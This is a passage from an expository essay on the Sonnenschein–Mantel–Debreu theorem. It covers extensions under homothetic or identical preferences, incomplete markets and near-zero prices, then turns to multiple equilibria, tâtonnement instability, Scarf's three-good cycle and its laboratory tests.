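| Consumer 2's trade | (−0.528, 0.396) | (−0.096, 0.128) |
| Total | (−0.4, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.4) |

In the first column, for instance, consumer 1 takes 0.2 times (0.64, −0.48) and consumer 2 takes 1.1 times (−0.48, 0.36).

When the price of the first good rises, consumer 1 buys about three times as much of it. Her choices are still consistent. At prices (0.6, 0.8) she could have made her other trade with 0.185 left over, but she preferred (0.128, −0.096). At prices (0.8, 0.6) she is 0.045 short of affording that trade. But the totals violate the weak axiom, because the group could have afforded each total at the other prices with 0.14 to spare, just as Anna and Ben could have afforded theirs.

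With two goods, Walras's law leaves one free number at each price vector, because every trade that costs nothing is a multiple of (−p₂, p₁). One continuous function that passes through both columns is

f(p) = 2.5(p₂ − p₁) · (−p₂, p₁)

For price vectors between those in the table, θ = 1 still works, and an endowment of one unit of each good is enough for each consumer. But if either price can fall to 0.1, θ has to be above 22, and if either can fall to 0.01, θ has to be above 247. The two consumers trade more as θ grows. With θ = 23, consumer 1 sells up to about 9 units of the second good, and with θ = 248, up to about 96, although total excess demand for either good never exceeds 2.5 in absolute value. Almost all of the two consumers' trades cancel out, and the target is the small difference that remains. No single θ works for all positive prices, and as Castro and Gothen note, the theorem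 fails if it has to hold at all of them.

### From consistent choices to preferences

After scaling, the negative of the distance to eᵢ no longer represents consumer i's preferences. We know only that her choices satisfy the strong axiom, which gives a ranking of the bundles she chooses. The theorem requires continuous, strictly convex and monotone preferences over all bundles, including those she never chooses. Debreu therefore has to extend the ranking without changing any of her choices.

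We can see that this is plausible by building her indifference surfaces from the trades she makes. For any number c, we can collect the trades she chooses when the price of good i is c or lower, then add every mixture of these trades and every trade that contains at least as much of each good as one of the mixtures. The resulting set should contain the trades at least as good for her as what she gets when the price of good i is c.

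Take a price vector p with pᵢ = c. Since qᵢ ≤ pᵢ and p · q < 1, the formula for p · zⁱ(q) implies that any other trade in the original collection costs more than zero at p. Mixing such trades, or adding goods to them, still leaves the cost above zero. The trade she chooses at p is therefore the only one in the whole set that she can afford, so it is her best choice.

As c falls, the sets shrink, and their boundaries can serve as a first version of her indifference surfaces. These surfaces have flat faces between the chosen trades, so they aren't strictly convex, and two of them may touch in places where she never chooses. The remaining step is to round off the flat parts and separate the surfaces while leaving the chosen trades and their budget planes in place. The multipliers have to be continuous for this, since otherwise the surfaces could jump as c changes.

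Chiappori and Ekeland's *Individual Excess Demands* gives a shorter argument, but it requires the target to be twice continuously differentiable, while Debreu's requires only continuity. They start with indirect utility, the highest utility a consumer can reach at given prices. In Debreu's construction it can be written as −pᵢ, since a lower price of good i brings her closer to her ideal. The indirect utility determines the direction of her trade at each price vector but not its size, and each choice of sizes gives a different excess demand function. Chiappori and Ekeland then look for an ordinary utility function that produces these trades. The trades fix its value and slope only on the surface they form, and it can be extended to other bundles in many ways.

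In the original integrability problem, a consumer's demand at all prices and incomes determines her preferences uniquely, at least in the smooth cases that Chiappori and Ekeland consider. When her endowment is fixed, prices alone determine her budget, so her choices cover one fewer dimension and many different preferences fit the same excess demand function.

### Why as many consumers as goods

The construction needs n consumers for a geometric reason. With two goods, someone whose sales exactly pay for their purchases either buys the first good and sells the second or does the opposite. Consumer 1 always buys the first good and consumer 2 always buys the second. Both are needed because changing the size of a consumer's trade cannot reverse its direction. With three goods, the trades with zero net cost form a plane, and each consumer's trade is an arrow in that plane. Adding positive multiples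 of two arrows reaches only the directions between them, but three arrows can reach every direction if no half-plane contains them all. With n goods, the trades with zero net cost fill n − 1 dimensions, and reaching every direction takes n arrows, one for each consumer.

In *Individual Excess Demands*, Chiappori and Ekeland note that n − 1 consumers are enough wherever the target isn't zero. The nth is needed only where the target is zero and the other trades have to cancel.

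The theorem can be proved with consumers other than Debreu's, so it doesn't depend on the odd utility function at the start of the proof. Castro and Gothen use Cobb–Douglas consumers who each own a single good, sell it and buy all the others, whereas Debreu's consumers each buy one good and sell the others. Positive multiples of the Cobb–Douglas trades also reach every direction. Chiappori and Ekeland's argument allows almost arbitrary indirect utilities, provided that the resulting trades point in sufficiently varied directions at every price vector.

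### Consumers made to order

In all these constructions, the target determines the sizes of the consumers' trades. The multiplier fᵢ(p) + θpᵢ contains the total excess demand for good i at prices p, so a different target requires different consumers. The consumers in the finished economy don't know the target, and their preferences and endowments are given, as in any exchange economy. The person doing the proof works backwards from f to find preferences that produce the right trades.

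The theorem is therefore about what rationality permits. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's textbook summarizes it as "anything goes", but this applies when we assume only that people maximize utility, without specifying which people. The proof doesn't require observing any households, and it gives no reason to think that its consumers resemble real ones. Tohmé calls a population of such consumers a "mock" economy. It has the same totals as the real economy at all the prices in question, so an observer who sees only those totals can't tell the two apart. An observer with records of what individual households own and buy could easily do so.

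Mantel returned to the idea in 1995 and tried to construct mock economies of n consumers with fixed-proportion preferences from a limited number of observations of total demand. He hoped to find a workable approximation to an economy whose members he couldn't observe. According to Tohmé, he also concluded that a full description of an economy needs facts that belong to the economy as a whole and that no individual holds. The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion by itself, because each economy in the proof consists of n people with preferences and endowments, and anyone who knew all those preferences and endowments could calculate f exactly.

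## How far the result extends and where it stops

The consumers in Debreu's proof can differ from one another in whatever way the target requires. Economists have studied whether total demand is better behaved when consumers are more alike, when there are fewer of them, or when they can make fewer kinds of trade, and most of these restrictions turn out not to help.

In the table, a global result covers a whole closed and bounded set of positive prices fixed in advance, as Debreu's theorem does. A local result covers only some neighbourhood of a given price vector, which may be tiny. "Any" function still has to satisfy homogeneity and the budget identity.

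| Assumption | Possible total demand | Prices covered |
|---|---|---|
| Each consumer's purchases are proportional to her income | Any twice differentiable function | Global |
| Everyone has the same preferences, and endowments are proportional but unequal | Any function | Global |
| Purchases are proportional to income, and either preferences are the same or endowments are proportional | The demand of a single consumer | All |
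| There are fewer consumers than goods | Partly restricted | One price vector |
| Incomes don't come from selling endowments | Any analytic (very smooth) function | Local |
| Some trades are impossible | Any continuous function | Global, with some prices excluded |
| No extra assumption, but prices can be arbitrarily close to zero | Restricted near zero prices | All |

### Purchases proportional to income

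Mantel (1976), in *Homothetic preferences and community excess demand functions*, assumed that all consumers have homothetic preferences. Such a consumer buys goods in the same proportions as her income grows, so doubling her income doubles everything she buys. This rules out people like Anna, who eats only apples at first and switches towards pears as she gets richer. With a fixed income, a consumer with homothetic preferences also obeys the law of demand.

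Mantel nevertheless found that n such consumers can generate any twice continuously differentiable target. Their endowments can be fixed in advance, up to a common scale factor k, as long as no endowment is a combination of the others. *An Extension of Mantel (1976) to Incomplete Markets* (Hens, 2001) sets out the decomposition behind the proof, which is easy to follow with two goods.

Suppose consumer 1 owns k units of the first good and consumer 2 owns k units of the second. Basket A contains 3/4 of a unit of the first good and 1/4 of a unit of the second, and basket B contains the reverse. Consumer 1 always spends 3/4 of her income on A and 1/4 on B, while consumer 2 spends 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B. At prices p₁ and p₂, they spend a total of k(3p₁/4 + p₂/4) on A, which is k times its price, so they buy k of these baskets at any prices. They also buy k of basket B. The baskets contain k units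 of each good in total, so aggregate excess demand is zero at all prices, even though the consumers trade.

The next step is to add the target Z. Consumer i changes her purchase of good j by

−pᵢ · ∂Zᵢ/∂pⱼ

This costs her nothing overall, because Z is homogeneous of degree zero. The changes sum across consumers to Zⱼ, by the formula Sonnenschein obtained by differentiating Walras's law. For the target in the previous section, at prices (0.6, 0.8), consumer 1's purchases change by (−1.488, 1.116) and consumer 2's by (1.088, −0.816). The total is (−0.4, 0.3), as required.

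It remains to check that these are still the choices of homothetic utility maximizers. What consumer i buys per unit of income is the gradient of the function

vᵢ(p) = aᵢ log(price of A) + (1 − aᵢ) log(price of B) − Zᵢ(p)/k

where aᵢ is the share she spends on A. Her choices come from homothetic preferences if vᵢ is concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. The logarithms are concave and the target may not be, but a large k makes the last term as small as we like. The same trick keeps her purchases positive. Large endowments therefore do the job that the constant θ did in Debreu's proof, and again the target is small compared with what people own.

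Assuming homothetic preferences does not make aggregate demand well behaved, because it restricts how each person responds to income without making different people respond alike. Carla and Dan already had homothetic preferences, and aggregate demand still depended on which of them owned the apples.

### The same preferences for everyone

In *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*, Kirman and Koch (1986) gave all consumers the same preferences and collinear (proportional) endowments, so one person might own three times as much of everything as another. Their relative wealth then doesn't depend on prices. Even so, a large enough finite number of such consumers can generate any given excess demand function, except in an arbitrarily small region near zero prices.

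To see why this is possible, suppose Anna still owns 4/3 of each fruit, but Ben now owns 4 of each and buys three times as much as he used to.

| | At prices (2, 1) | At prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, with income 4, buys | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Ben, with income 12, buys | (3.6, 4.8) | (0, 6) |
| Together they buy | (5.6, 4.8) | (1.6, 7.2) |

Anna can't afford either of Ben's bundles at either set of prices, so her choices never contradict his. All four purchases fit a single ranking, with (3.6, 4.8) first, followed by (0, 6), (1.6, 1.2) and (2, 0). Anna and Ben can therefore have identical preferences, but their total demand violates the weak axiom. Together they have 16 to spend, and each total was affordable when they chose the other, at a cost of 10.4 in one case and 15.2 in the other.

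Identical preferences don't imply similar behaviour when incomes differ. A preference ordering covers what someone would choose when poor and when rich, and these choices can be as different as those of two unrelated people. Kirman and Koch allow any distribution of relative wealth that is independent of prices, except perfect equality. That case must be excluded because people with the same preferences and the same endowment would all make the same choice, so total demand would just be a multiple of one person's.

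If endowments are collinear and each consumer obeys the law of demand, total demand also obeys it for price changes that leave the value of the total endowment unchanged. Quah points out that such changes leave every individual income unchanged as well. This does not apply to Anna and Ben, because neither obeys the law. Homothetic consumers do obey it, and Hens notes that a population with homothetic preferences is equivalent to one consumer if preferences are also identical or endowments are collinear. This fits Mantel's theorem, which requires endowments that are not collinear.

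Identical homothetic preferences guarantee a single equilibrium, but the combination has to hold exactly. In *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, Gjerstad (1996) contrasts this case with economies whose members have slightly different tastes, which can have several equilibria.

The economist S. Abu Turab Rizvi argued in 1994 that Mantel's theorem and Kirman and Koch's theorem refute the idea that the SMD results need very different consumers or unusual endowments (quoted in Vienneau 2013, *S. Abu Turab Rizvi, Not Steve Keen*). They do if "different" refers to preferences, but the consumers still have to behave differently, and in Kirman and Koch's theorem the differences come from wealth. The shared preferences also have to suit the target aggregate excess demand. Neither theorem shows how often a population with ordinary tastes would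 produce such demand.

### Fewer consumers than goods

Debreu's construction needs as many consumers as goods. Polemarchakis and Geanakoplos (1980), in *On the Disaggregation of Excess Demand Functions*, showed that a smaller number, m, can match the value of any smooth target excess demand function at a given price vector, along with its rates of change in m independent directions of price change. If the target isn't zero at that price vector, m consumers can match its rates of change in m + 1 directions.

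The remaining restrictions come from substitution effects. With ten goods and three consumers whose net trades are independent of one another, the changes in relative prices that make nobody richer or poorer form a space of six dimensions. All three consumers respond to these changes only by substituting between goods, so on balance their total purchases can't move in the same direction as prices. The response within this space must also be symmetric. The space must exist, although an observer who sees only the totals doesn't know in advance where it lies.

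Polemarchakis and Geanakoplos showed, as a by-product of their proof, that the rates of change of even a single consumer's demand at one point aren't enough to separate the substitution effect from the income effect. Her income comes from her endowment, so it changes only when prices do, and the two effects always occur together.

A related restriction applies to households whose members reach efficient decisions. If the household has k members, its Slutsky matrix must be the sum of a symmetric, negative semidefinite matrix and a matrix of rank at most k − 1. The second matrix reflects shifts in how the members divide their income, which an outsider can't see. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, this condition restricts the household's demand only if there are at least 2k + 1 goods, which is five for a couple.

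Restrictions of this kind are useful for small groups but of little use for national statistics, where millions of consumers buy goods sorted into perhaps a few hundred categories. If we distinguish goods by date, place and event, as Debreu does, there may well be more goods than people, but nobody observes prices for all of them.

### Incomes that don't depend on endowments

Debreu's and Mantel's proofs both rely on the fact that consumers in an exchange economy can make very large trades that almost cancel out. In a theory of ordinary market demand, each consumer instead has an income to spend and can't buy a negative quantity of any good, and these limits rule out some aggregate demand functions.

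Suppose each consumer has an income of 1 and, at prices of 2 for apples and 1 for pears, they collectively buy only apples. Since nobody can buy a negative number of pears, each consumer must buy half an apple and no pears. Now suppose that when the prices are reversed, they collectively buy only pears. Each then buys half a pear, although half an apple would have cost only 0.5. Half a pear would also have cost only 0.5 at the old prices, so every consumer violates the weak axiom. Sonnenschein found a counterexample of this general sort in the 1970s, which ruled out a global theorem.

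The local question took much longer to settle. By 1977 Sonnenschein, Erwin Diewert and Mantel had shown that n consumers can match any market demand function's value and rates of change at one price vector. In 1982 Wayne Shafer and Sonnenschein asked whether the match could extend to a neighbourhood of that vector. Chiappori and Ekeland credit J. Andreu with a positive answer that year for finite sets of prices and incomes. They gave the first answer for a continuous range of prices.

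Their problem is harder than Debreu's because the budget fixes the size of each person's purchases. Let Vⁱ(p) be the highest utility that consumer i can reach at prices p with an income of 1, and let ∇Vⁱ be its gradient. Her demand is ∇Vⁱ/(p · ∇Vⁱ), so the functions Vⁱ have to satisfy

X(p) = Σ ∇Vⁱ/(p · ∇Vⁱ)

where X is the target. With excess demand, we could replace the denominators by any suitable multipliers. Here they are fixed, and we have to solve a system of nonlinear differential equations for all the Vⁱ at once.

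Chiappori and Ekeland first solve a linear approximation to the system at one point, but this solution may not extend to the full system. For example, if a function must have slope f and also slope g, and f and g agree only at the starting point, the linear approximation has a solution but the full system doesn't. The Cartan–Kähler theorem from differential geometry gives conditions under which a solution extends, and Chiappori and Ekeland spend most of their proof checking these conditions.

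They conclude that n consumers can generate any analytic target near a given price vector. An analytic function equals a power series near each point, which is more demanding than having derivatives of every order. Each consumer's purchases at those prices can be chosen freely, as long as they are positive, fit her budget and add up to the target. Incomes can be equal, unequal or any positive analytic functions of prices with the right total, so fixing the distribution of income in advance doesn't restrict total demand locally. If the income distribution can also be chosen to suit the target, about half as many consumers are enough.

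The theorem doesn't specify how large the neighbourhood is, and Chiappori and Ekeland leave open whether it holds for smooth functions that aren't analytic. It therefore gives much less freedom than Debreu's theorem. Large price changes can reveal inconsistencies, like the one with apples and pears, that small changes can't.

### Incomplete markets

The basic model assumes a market for every good, including goods delivered only if some event occurs. In reality, people can't insure against everything. Economists call markets incomplete when the available assets can't produce every pattern of payments across future events. Incompleteness shrinks the set of feasible trades, and one might hope that it also limits how total demand can behave.

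The early results were local. Bottazzi and Hens (1996), in *Excess Demand Functions and Incomplete Markets*, studied real assets, which pay in goods, and constructed economies that match a target's rates of change at a single point. Chiappori and Ekeland (1999), in *Disaggregation of excess demand functions in incomplete markets*, extended the match to a neighbourhood for analytic targets, under a technical condition on how the feasible trades vary with prices. If the feasible trades at each price vector form a K-dimensional space, K consumers are enough, or K + 1 where markets clear. Fewer consumers are needed when markets are missing, because their trades have fewer directions to cover.

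This result does not guarantee that the utility functions have the expected-utility form, in which a consumer weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Much of the economics of risk assumes that form.

Hens obtained a global result for assets that pay in a single consumption good, even with homothetic preferences. He adapted Mantel's proof because Debreu's can produce consumers who dislike a good. In one of his examples, a single asset pays 1, 1 and −2 in three possible events. A consumer built by Debreu's method has marginal utilities in the proportions 5, −1 and 2, so she would rather consume less in the second event.

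With several goods there is a further problem, because demand can jump at prices that make an asset redundant. Suppose one asset pays an apple and another pays a pear, whatever happens. If the relative price of apples and pears differs between events, the two assets offer different kinds of insurance. If it is the same in every event, their payments are proportional and one of them is redundant, so the space of feasible trades loses a dimension. Momi (2003), in *Excess demand functions with incomplete markets*, excludes these prices. He shows that in a two-period economy with real assets, continuity, homogeneity and Walras's law are again the only restrictions on any closed and bounded set of prices where the budget set keeps its dimension.

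### Prices close to zero

All the global results keep prices away from zero. This matters because Castro and Gothen show that total excess demand must satisfy two conditions as the price of good i falls to zero while other prices stay fixed. They assume that consumers always want some of every good and that the economy contains a positive amount of each.

- Excess demand for every other good stays bounded. Nobody can spend more than their income on good j, and incomes approach the value of people's other possessions.
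- Excess demand for good i grows without limit. Someone owns something other than good i, so her income stays above some positive level while good i becomes almost free.

Debreu's arrows must point inwards along the edge of the set of prices, towards a higher price for the nearly free good, and this restricts how they can point in the middle. With two goods, excess demand for the first good must go from positive to negative as its relative price rises. If it crosses zero cleanly each time, it therefore crosses downwards exactly once more than upwards.

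The Brouwer degree generalizes this count to any number of goods. Each equilibrium counts as +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a determinant formed from the rates of change, and the degree is the sum. Castro and Gothen credit Yves Balasko with showing in 1986 that the degree of an aggregate excess demand function over all positive prices is always 1 or −1, depending on the number of goods. So a function with no equilibrium, or with exactly two clean crossings, can't be the excess demand of such an economy.

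The target from the previous section, 2.5(p₂ − p₁) · (−p₂, p₁), violates the boundary conditions. When the first good is almost free, the target has an excess supply of about 2.5 units, where a real economy would have a huge excess demand. Debreu's theorem still provides an economy that matches the target while both prices are at least ε. But if that economy meets Castro and Gothen's assumptions, excess demand for the first good must become positive at some price below ε, so it must pass through zero. The same happens with the second good when its price is below ε. The economy therefore has at least three equilibria, one at equal prices and two at extreme prices where it need not match the target.

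Nobody has yet found a full replacement for the theorem that covers all positive prices. Castro and Gothen take a step towards one by scaling the trades of their Cobb–Douglas consumers. The multipliers stay between two positive constants, so demand still grows without bound as prices approach zero. The scaled trades can generate every smooth function that is close enough to the original aggregate excess demand at all prices. Covering all positive prices therefore doesn't bring back an exact condition such as Slutsky symmetry, since a slight change to the function would break it. But the functions generated this way resemble Cobb–Douglas aggregate excess demand, so the construction doesn't show that very different ones are possible. Castro and Gothen leave open whether, for every aggregate excess demand function, all smooth functions close enough to it are also aggregate excess demand functions.

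Balasko's result corrects the slogan "anything goes", but it does little to weaken the criticism of general equilibrium theory based on the SMD theorem. Kirman (1989), in *The Intrinsic Limits of Modern Economic Theory*, argues that economists have no theoretical justification for assuming that equilibrium is unique and stable, and Balasko's result does not provide one. The degree guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it is as consistent with three equilibria as with one. In the two-good example, the boundary conditions create the extra equilibria. The degree also does not determine whether prices would move towards an equilibrium, because with three or more goods the arrows can turn in circles far from the edge.

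Kirman blames the arbitrariness on the assumption that people act independently, and suggests that making their behaviour dependent or similar might restrict total demand. This explanation is open to question, because his own theorem with Koch shows that giving everyone the same preferences isn't enough. People would have to spend additional income in similar ways, or at least the differences in how they spend it could not be correlated with what they buy and sell in a way that removes the restriction.

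## Multiple equilibria and prices that do not settle

An economy can have several equilibria even if its consumers are much simpler than the ones in Debreu's proof. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's textbook gives an example with two consumers and two goods. If x and y are the amounts of the two goods, the consumers' utilities are

u₁ = x − y^(−8)/8, u₂ = y − x^(−8)/8

Consumer 1 owns 2 units of the first good and r units of the second, and consumer 2 owns r units of the first and 2 of the second, where r = 2^(8/9) − 2^(1/9) ≈ 0.772.

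Let t be the price of the first good divided by the price of the second. An extra unit of the first good always adds 1 to consumer 1's utility, and an extra unit of the second adds y^(−9). At her best bundle, the ratio of these two numbers equals the price ratio, so y^(−9) = 1/t. She therefore consumes t^(1/9) units of the second good and spends the rest of her income on the first. Consumer 2 faces the same problem with the goods swapped. He consumes t^(−1/9) units of the first good and spends the rest on the second, which gives him 2 + rt − t^(8/9) units of it. Adding their demands for the second good and subtracting the total endowment of 2 + r leaves

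Z₂ = t^(1/9) − t^(8/9) + r(t − 1)

This is zero at t = 1. At t = 2 it equals 2^(1/9) − 2^(8/9) + r, which is zero by the choice of r. Swapping the two goods and the two consumers leaves the economy unchanged, so t = 1/2 is also an equilibrium. There are no others, because writing s for t^(1/9) turns Z₂ = 0 into rs⁹ − s⁸ + s − r = 0. The coefficients change sign three times, so Descartes's rule of signs allows at most three positive solutions.

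The cause is the same one that made demand rise with price when Carla owned the apples. Consumer 1 sells the first good but spends all her extra income on it, so a rise in its price gives her more money to spend on it. Substitution is weak because consumption of the other good changes only with the ninth root of the price ratio. Near t = 1, the income effects are slightly stronger than the substitution effects, so excess demand for the first good rises with its price.

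The consumers would disagree about which equilibrium is best. Consumer 1's utility is about 1.46 at a price ratio of 1/2, 1.65 at 1 and 1.78 at 2, and consumer 2's utilities are the same in reverse order.

### Small transfers and large price changes

Suppose a government takes a small amount of the second good from consumer 2 and gives it to consumer 1. Consumer 1 spends the value of the gift on the first good, so excess demand for the first good rises at every price. The new equilibria have the following price ratios.

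| Amount transferred | Equilibrium price ratios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 1.00 and 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.58, 0.82 and 2.10 |
| 0.002 | 2.19 |

If the economy starts at a price ratio of 0.50, the smaller transfer raises it to 0.58. The larger transfer, which is less than 0.1% of the total stock, removes the two lower equilibria, and the relative price of the first good has to more than quadruple. The example is extreme because excess demand for the first good stays within 0.002 units of zero at every price ratio between 1/2 and 2, so a very small transfer can remove equilibria. But the difficulty is general. An economist who knew everything about both consumers could calculate all the equilibria and still not know which one would follow a change in policy.

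This matters for the common argument that a government can redistribute wealth once and leave the rest to the market. The argument relies on the second welfare theorem, according to which, under suitable conditions, any efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium after the right redistribution of endowments. Ackerman (1999), in *Still Dead After All These Years*, objects that the argument assumes a unique and stable equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the market may reach the wrong one, and if the right one is unstable, the market may never reach it or may not stay there.

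### How many equilibria there can be

In 1977 Andreu Mas-Colell showed how little the theory restricts the set of equilibrium prices. For any nonempty closed set of relative prices bounded away from zero, some economy with as many consumers as goods has exactly that set as its equilibrium prices. The set can contain one price vector or fifty, or it can be a whole curve.

Debreu's theorem makes this plausible. Suppose we have an excess demand function with a single equilibrium, somewhere in the chosen set. We can multiply it by a function of prices that is zero on the set and positive everywhere else, such as the distance from the set. The product still satisfies Walras's law, and it is zero exactly on the chosen set. By Debreu's theorem, there are consumers whose aggregate excess demand equals this product at all prices above some ε. We still have to choose them so that they don't create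 further equilibria at lower prices.

However, Debreu proved in 1970 that the number of equilibria is finite for almost all endowments. In the transfer example, the two lower equilibria merge at a transfer between 0.001 and 0.002. The graph of excess demand touches zero there without crossing it, and the economy has two equilibria. A slightly different transfer gives one or three, depending on the direction of the change. Economists call an economy regular if the graph crosses zero with a nonzero slope at every equilibrium. With more goods, the corresponding condition is on the matrix of rates of change. Egbert Dierker showed in 1972 that a regular economy has an odd number of equilibria, because each counts as +1 or −1 and the total is always 1 or −1. Castro and Gothen recently strengthened the result on finiteness. They find that in any open set of excess demand functions over all positive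 prices, the functions with finitely many equilibria form an open and dense subset. Small enough changes to such a function therefore keep the number finite, and every function in the set can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one with finitely many equilibria.

In a regular economy each equilibrium is also locally unique, meaning that there are no others right next to it. This saves part of the usual method of prediction. Let θ be something that a policy changes, such as the size of a transfer, and fix the price of one good. For a small change dθ, the equilibrium prices near the old ones change by

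dp = −(∂Z/∂p)⁻¹ (∂Z/∂θ) dθ

An economist with good estimates of these rates of change can predict the effect of a small policy without knowing the other equilibria. She can't use the formula to work out how small the policy has to be, and as the example shows, 0.002 units may be too much. The theory doesn't determine the signs of these rates either, because by Sonnenschein's result for a single price vector, ∂Z/∂p can be almost anything. The transfer raises demand for the first good at every price, but in the middle equilibrium of the table that good's price falls from 1 to 0.82.

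The formula also assumes that prices reach the new equilibrium, but in this case they wouldn't. If the price ratio is slightly above the middle equilibrium, the first good is in excess demand, so tâtonnement pushes its price up further. If the ratio is slightly below, the price falls. Prices therefore move away from the middle equilibrium and toward one of the outer two, both of which attract nearby prices.

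### Prices in motion

With two goods, tâtonnement always ends at an equilibrium if prices adjust continuously. The relative price can only rise or fall, and it can't pass an equilibrium without stopping there. With three goods, there are two relative prices, and they can circle an equilibrium without reaching it.

In continuous time the rule is dp/dt = Z(p), so each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good. The sum of squared prices then changes at the rate 2p · Z(p), which is zero by Walras's law, so prices stay on a sphere. The arrows that Debreu attached to the points of that sphere are the velocities of prices. Away from zero prices, these arrows can form any continuous pattern, including one that makes prices circle forever, and by Debreu's theorem, there are consumers whose excess demand produces it.

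Ackerman writes that cycles of any length and chaos can arise in this way. With three goods, continuous tâtonnement can cycle but can't be chaotic, because prices follow a path on a surface, and a path that cannot cross itself has too little room there for chaos. With four goods, chaos is possible. If the auctioneer changes prices in steps rather than continuously, prices can jump over an equilibrium, and even two goods can produce chaos. According to Ackerman, the mathematician Donald Saari also showed in 1992 that an economy can behave arbitrarily badly even if every smaller group of its goods satisfies conditions that guarantee stability. Adding one more market can therefore destabilize a stable model.

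Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green defend economics against such complaints by noting that the field has always concentrated on the equations of equilibrium, while physics and ecology give more attention to laws of change. Ackerman replies that every application of the theory relies on some dynamics, since an equilibrium that small disturbances destroy is of no practical interest. He seems right about policy advice, but the SMD theorem leaves open whether economies with simpler consumers have such fragile equilibria.

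### Scarf's economy

Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, found a simple economy whose prices never settle, twelve years before Sonnenschein's first results. Economists knew that tâtonnement converges when there is only one consumer, when there are only two goods, or when a higher price for any good raises excess demand for all the others. But nobody had produced an example of global instability from utility maximization before Scarf's.

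There are three consumers and three goods. Each consumer owns one unit of one good and wants to consume it with an equal amount of another. Consumer 1 owns the first good and wants it with the second, consumer 2 owns the second and wants it with the third, and consumer 3 owns the third and wants it with the first. A consumer gains nothing from the good she doesn't want, or from having more of one wanted good than of the other.

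Consumer 1 has an income of p₁, and a pair with one unit of each good she wants costs p₁ + p₂. She buys p₁/(p₁ + p₂) pairs. Subtracting her endowment, and doing the same for the others, gives these excess demands:

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer 1 | −p₂/(p₁ + p₂) | p₁/(p₁ + p₂) | 0 |
| Consumer 2 | 0 | −p₃/(p₂ + p₃) | p₂/(p₂ + p₃) |
| Consumer 3 | p₃/(p₃ + p₁) | 0 | −p₁/(p₃ + p₁) |

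The market for the first good clears if p₃/(p₃ + p₁) = p₂/(p₁ + p₂), which simplifies to p₂ = p₃. Similarly, the market for the second good clears only if p₁ = p₃. The three prices are therefore equal in the only equilibrium, and each consumer sells half a unit.

To see what happens elsewhere, consider the product of the three prices. Under tâtonnement it changes at the rate

p₂p₃Z₁ + p₁p₃Z₂ + p₁p₂Z₃

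Consumer 1's contribution to this sum is p₃(p₁² − p₂²)/(p₁ + p₂), which simplifies to p₃(p₁ − p₂). Consumer 2 contributes p₁(p₂ − p₃), and consumer 3 contributes p₂(p₃ − p₁). When we multiply these out, all the terms cancel, so the sum is zero and the product of the prices never changes.

The sum of squared prices never changes either. If it is 3, equilibrium is at (1, 1, 1), where the product is 1. Every other positive price vector with the same sum of squares has a smaller product, so prices that start away from equilibrium can't converge to it. No price can approach zero either, because the product would shrink. Prices therefore follow a closed curve around the equilibrium, and they never stop because there is no equilibrium on the curve.

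If prices start at (2, 1, 1), the first good is expensive, but its market clears. Consumer 1 is rich and buys more of the second good, which is in excess demand by 1/6 of a unit. Consumer 3 has to sell more of the third good to pay for the first, so the third good is in excess supply by 1/6 of a unit. The price of the second good therefore rises and the price of the third falls. High prices then pass from the first good to the second, then to the third, and back to the first.

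Prices still follow closed curves if the third price is fixed at 1 and only the other two move. The quantity that stays constant is then p₁p₂ exp(−(p₁² + p₂²)/2).

This economy has no substitution effects, and each consumer owns only one good. If consumers substituted even slightly between goods, the orbits near the equilibrium would become inward spirals. Scarf anticipated the objection that the example was too special and constructed others with smooth preferences and less extreme endowments. In these, a rise in a good's price near equilibrium increases excess demand for that good, so nearby prices move away from the equilibrium and approach a cycle some distance from it. He found that this instability doesn't require a delicate choice of numbers and concluded that it seemed relatively common, although he couldn't say exactly which economies are unstable.

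Scarf suggested several ways to interpret the examples. Real economies might be unstable in this way, and the instability might explain part of the business cycle. The adjustment rule might be wrong, since it describes a process over time but leaves out saving and interest. Or the tastes and endowments in the examples might not occur in reality.

### Scarf's economy in the laboratory

Experiments can test the adjustment rule separately, because the experimenter can choose participants' tastes by paying them according to what they hold at the end of a trading period. The payment formula serves as the utility function. Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, set up versions of Scarf's economy in which people traded through a double auction, where participants post offers to buy and sell and a trade takes place whenever two offers match.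 There is no auctioneer, and people trade at prices that don't clear the market. Average prices in each period nevertheless moved as tâtonnement predicts, converging in the versions where the theory predicts convergence and orbiting in the predicted direction where it predicts an orbit.

Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018), in *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, chose payments and endowments for which tâtonnement predicts that prices will spiral outward. They ran six sessions at the California Institute of Technology between November 2002 and July 2003. Each session had 9 to 18 participants, divided equally among three types, and 9 to 19 trading periods of 8 to 18 minutes. Holdings went back to their starting values after every period. The third good served as money. In half of the sessions, the types were as follows.

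| Type | Wants | Starts with | Holds in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 800 of good 3 | 10 of good 2, 600 of good 3 |
| 2 | Goods 1 and 3 | 20 of good 1 | 15 of good 1, 200 of good 3 |
| 3 | Goods 1 and 2 | 40 of good 2 | 5 of good 1, 30 of good 2 |

The equilibrium prices are 40 for the first good and 20 for the second. In the other half, Gillen and colleagues changed the payments and gave each type a different good to start with. This left the equilibrium prices the same but reversed the direction in which prices should spiral. In all but the first session, a practice period with both prices fixed at 25 gave everyone the same starting point.

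Prices generally moved in the predicted direction in both treatments, and away from equilibrium. Among the trades that the researchers compared, the average distance from the equilibrium prices rose from about 18 units of the third good in the first trades to about 37 in the last. This upward trend is statistically significant when all six sessions are combined. It is positive in every session but significant in only two, so the evidence for the spiral comes mostly from the combined data. By the end of a period, participants had earned on average about 75 percent of what they would have earned at equilibrium. They hadn't run out of time, since in most periods nobody traded in the last minute.

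The price of each good responded mainly to excess demand for that good and only slightly to other markets. Walras's rule therefore seems to describe real traders quite well, at least in these markets, and that is why prices did not settle. The experiments don't measure how often people have tastes and endowments like the ones the researchers assigned.

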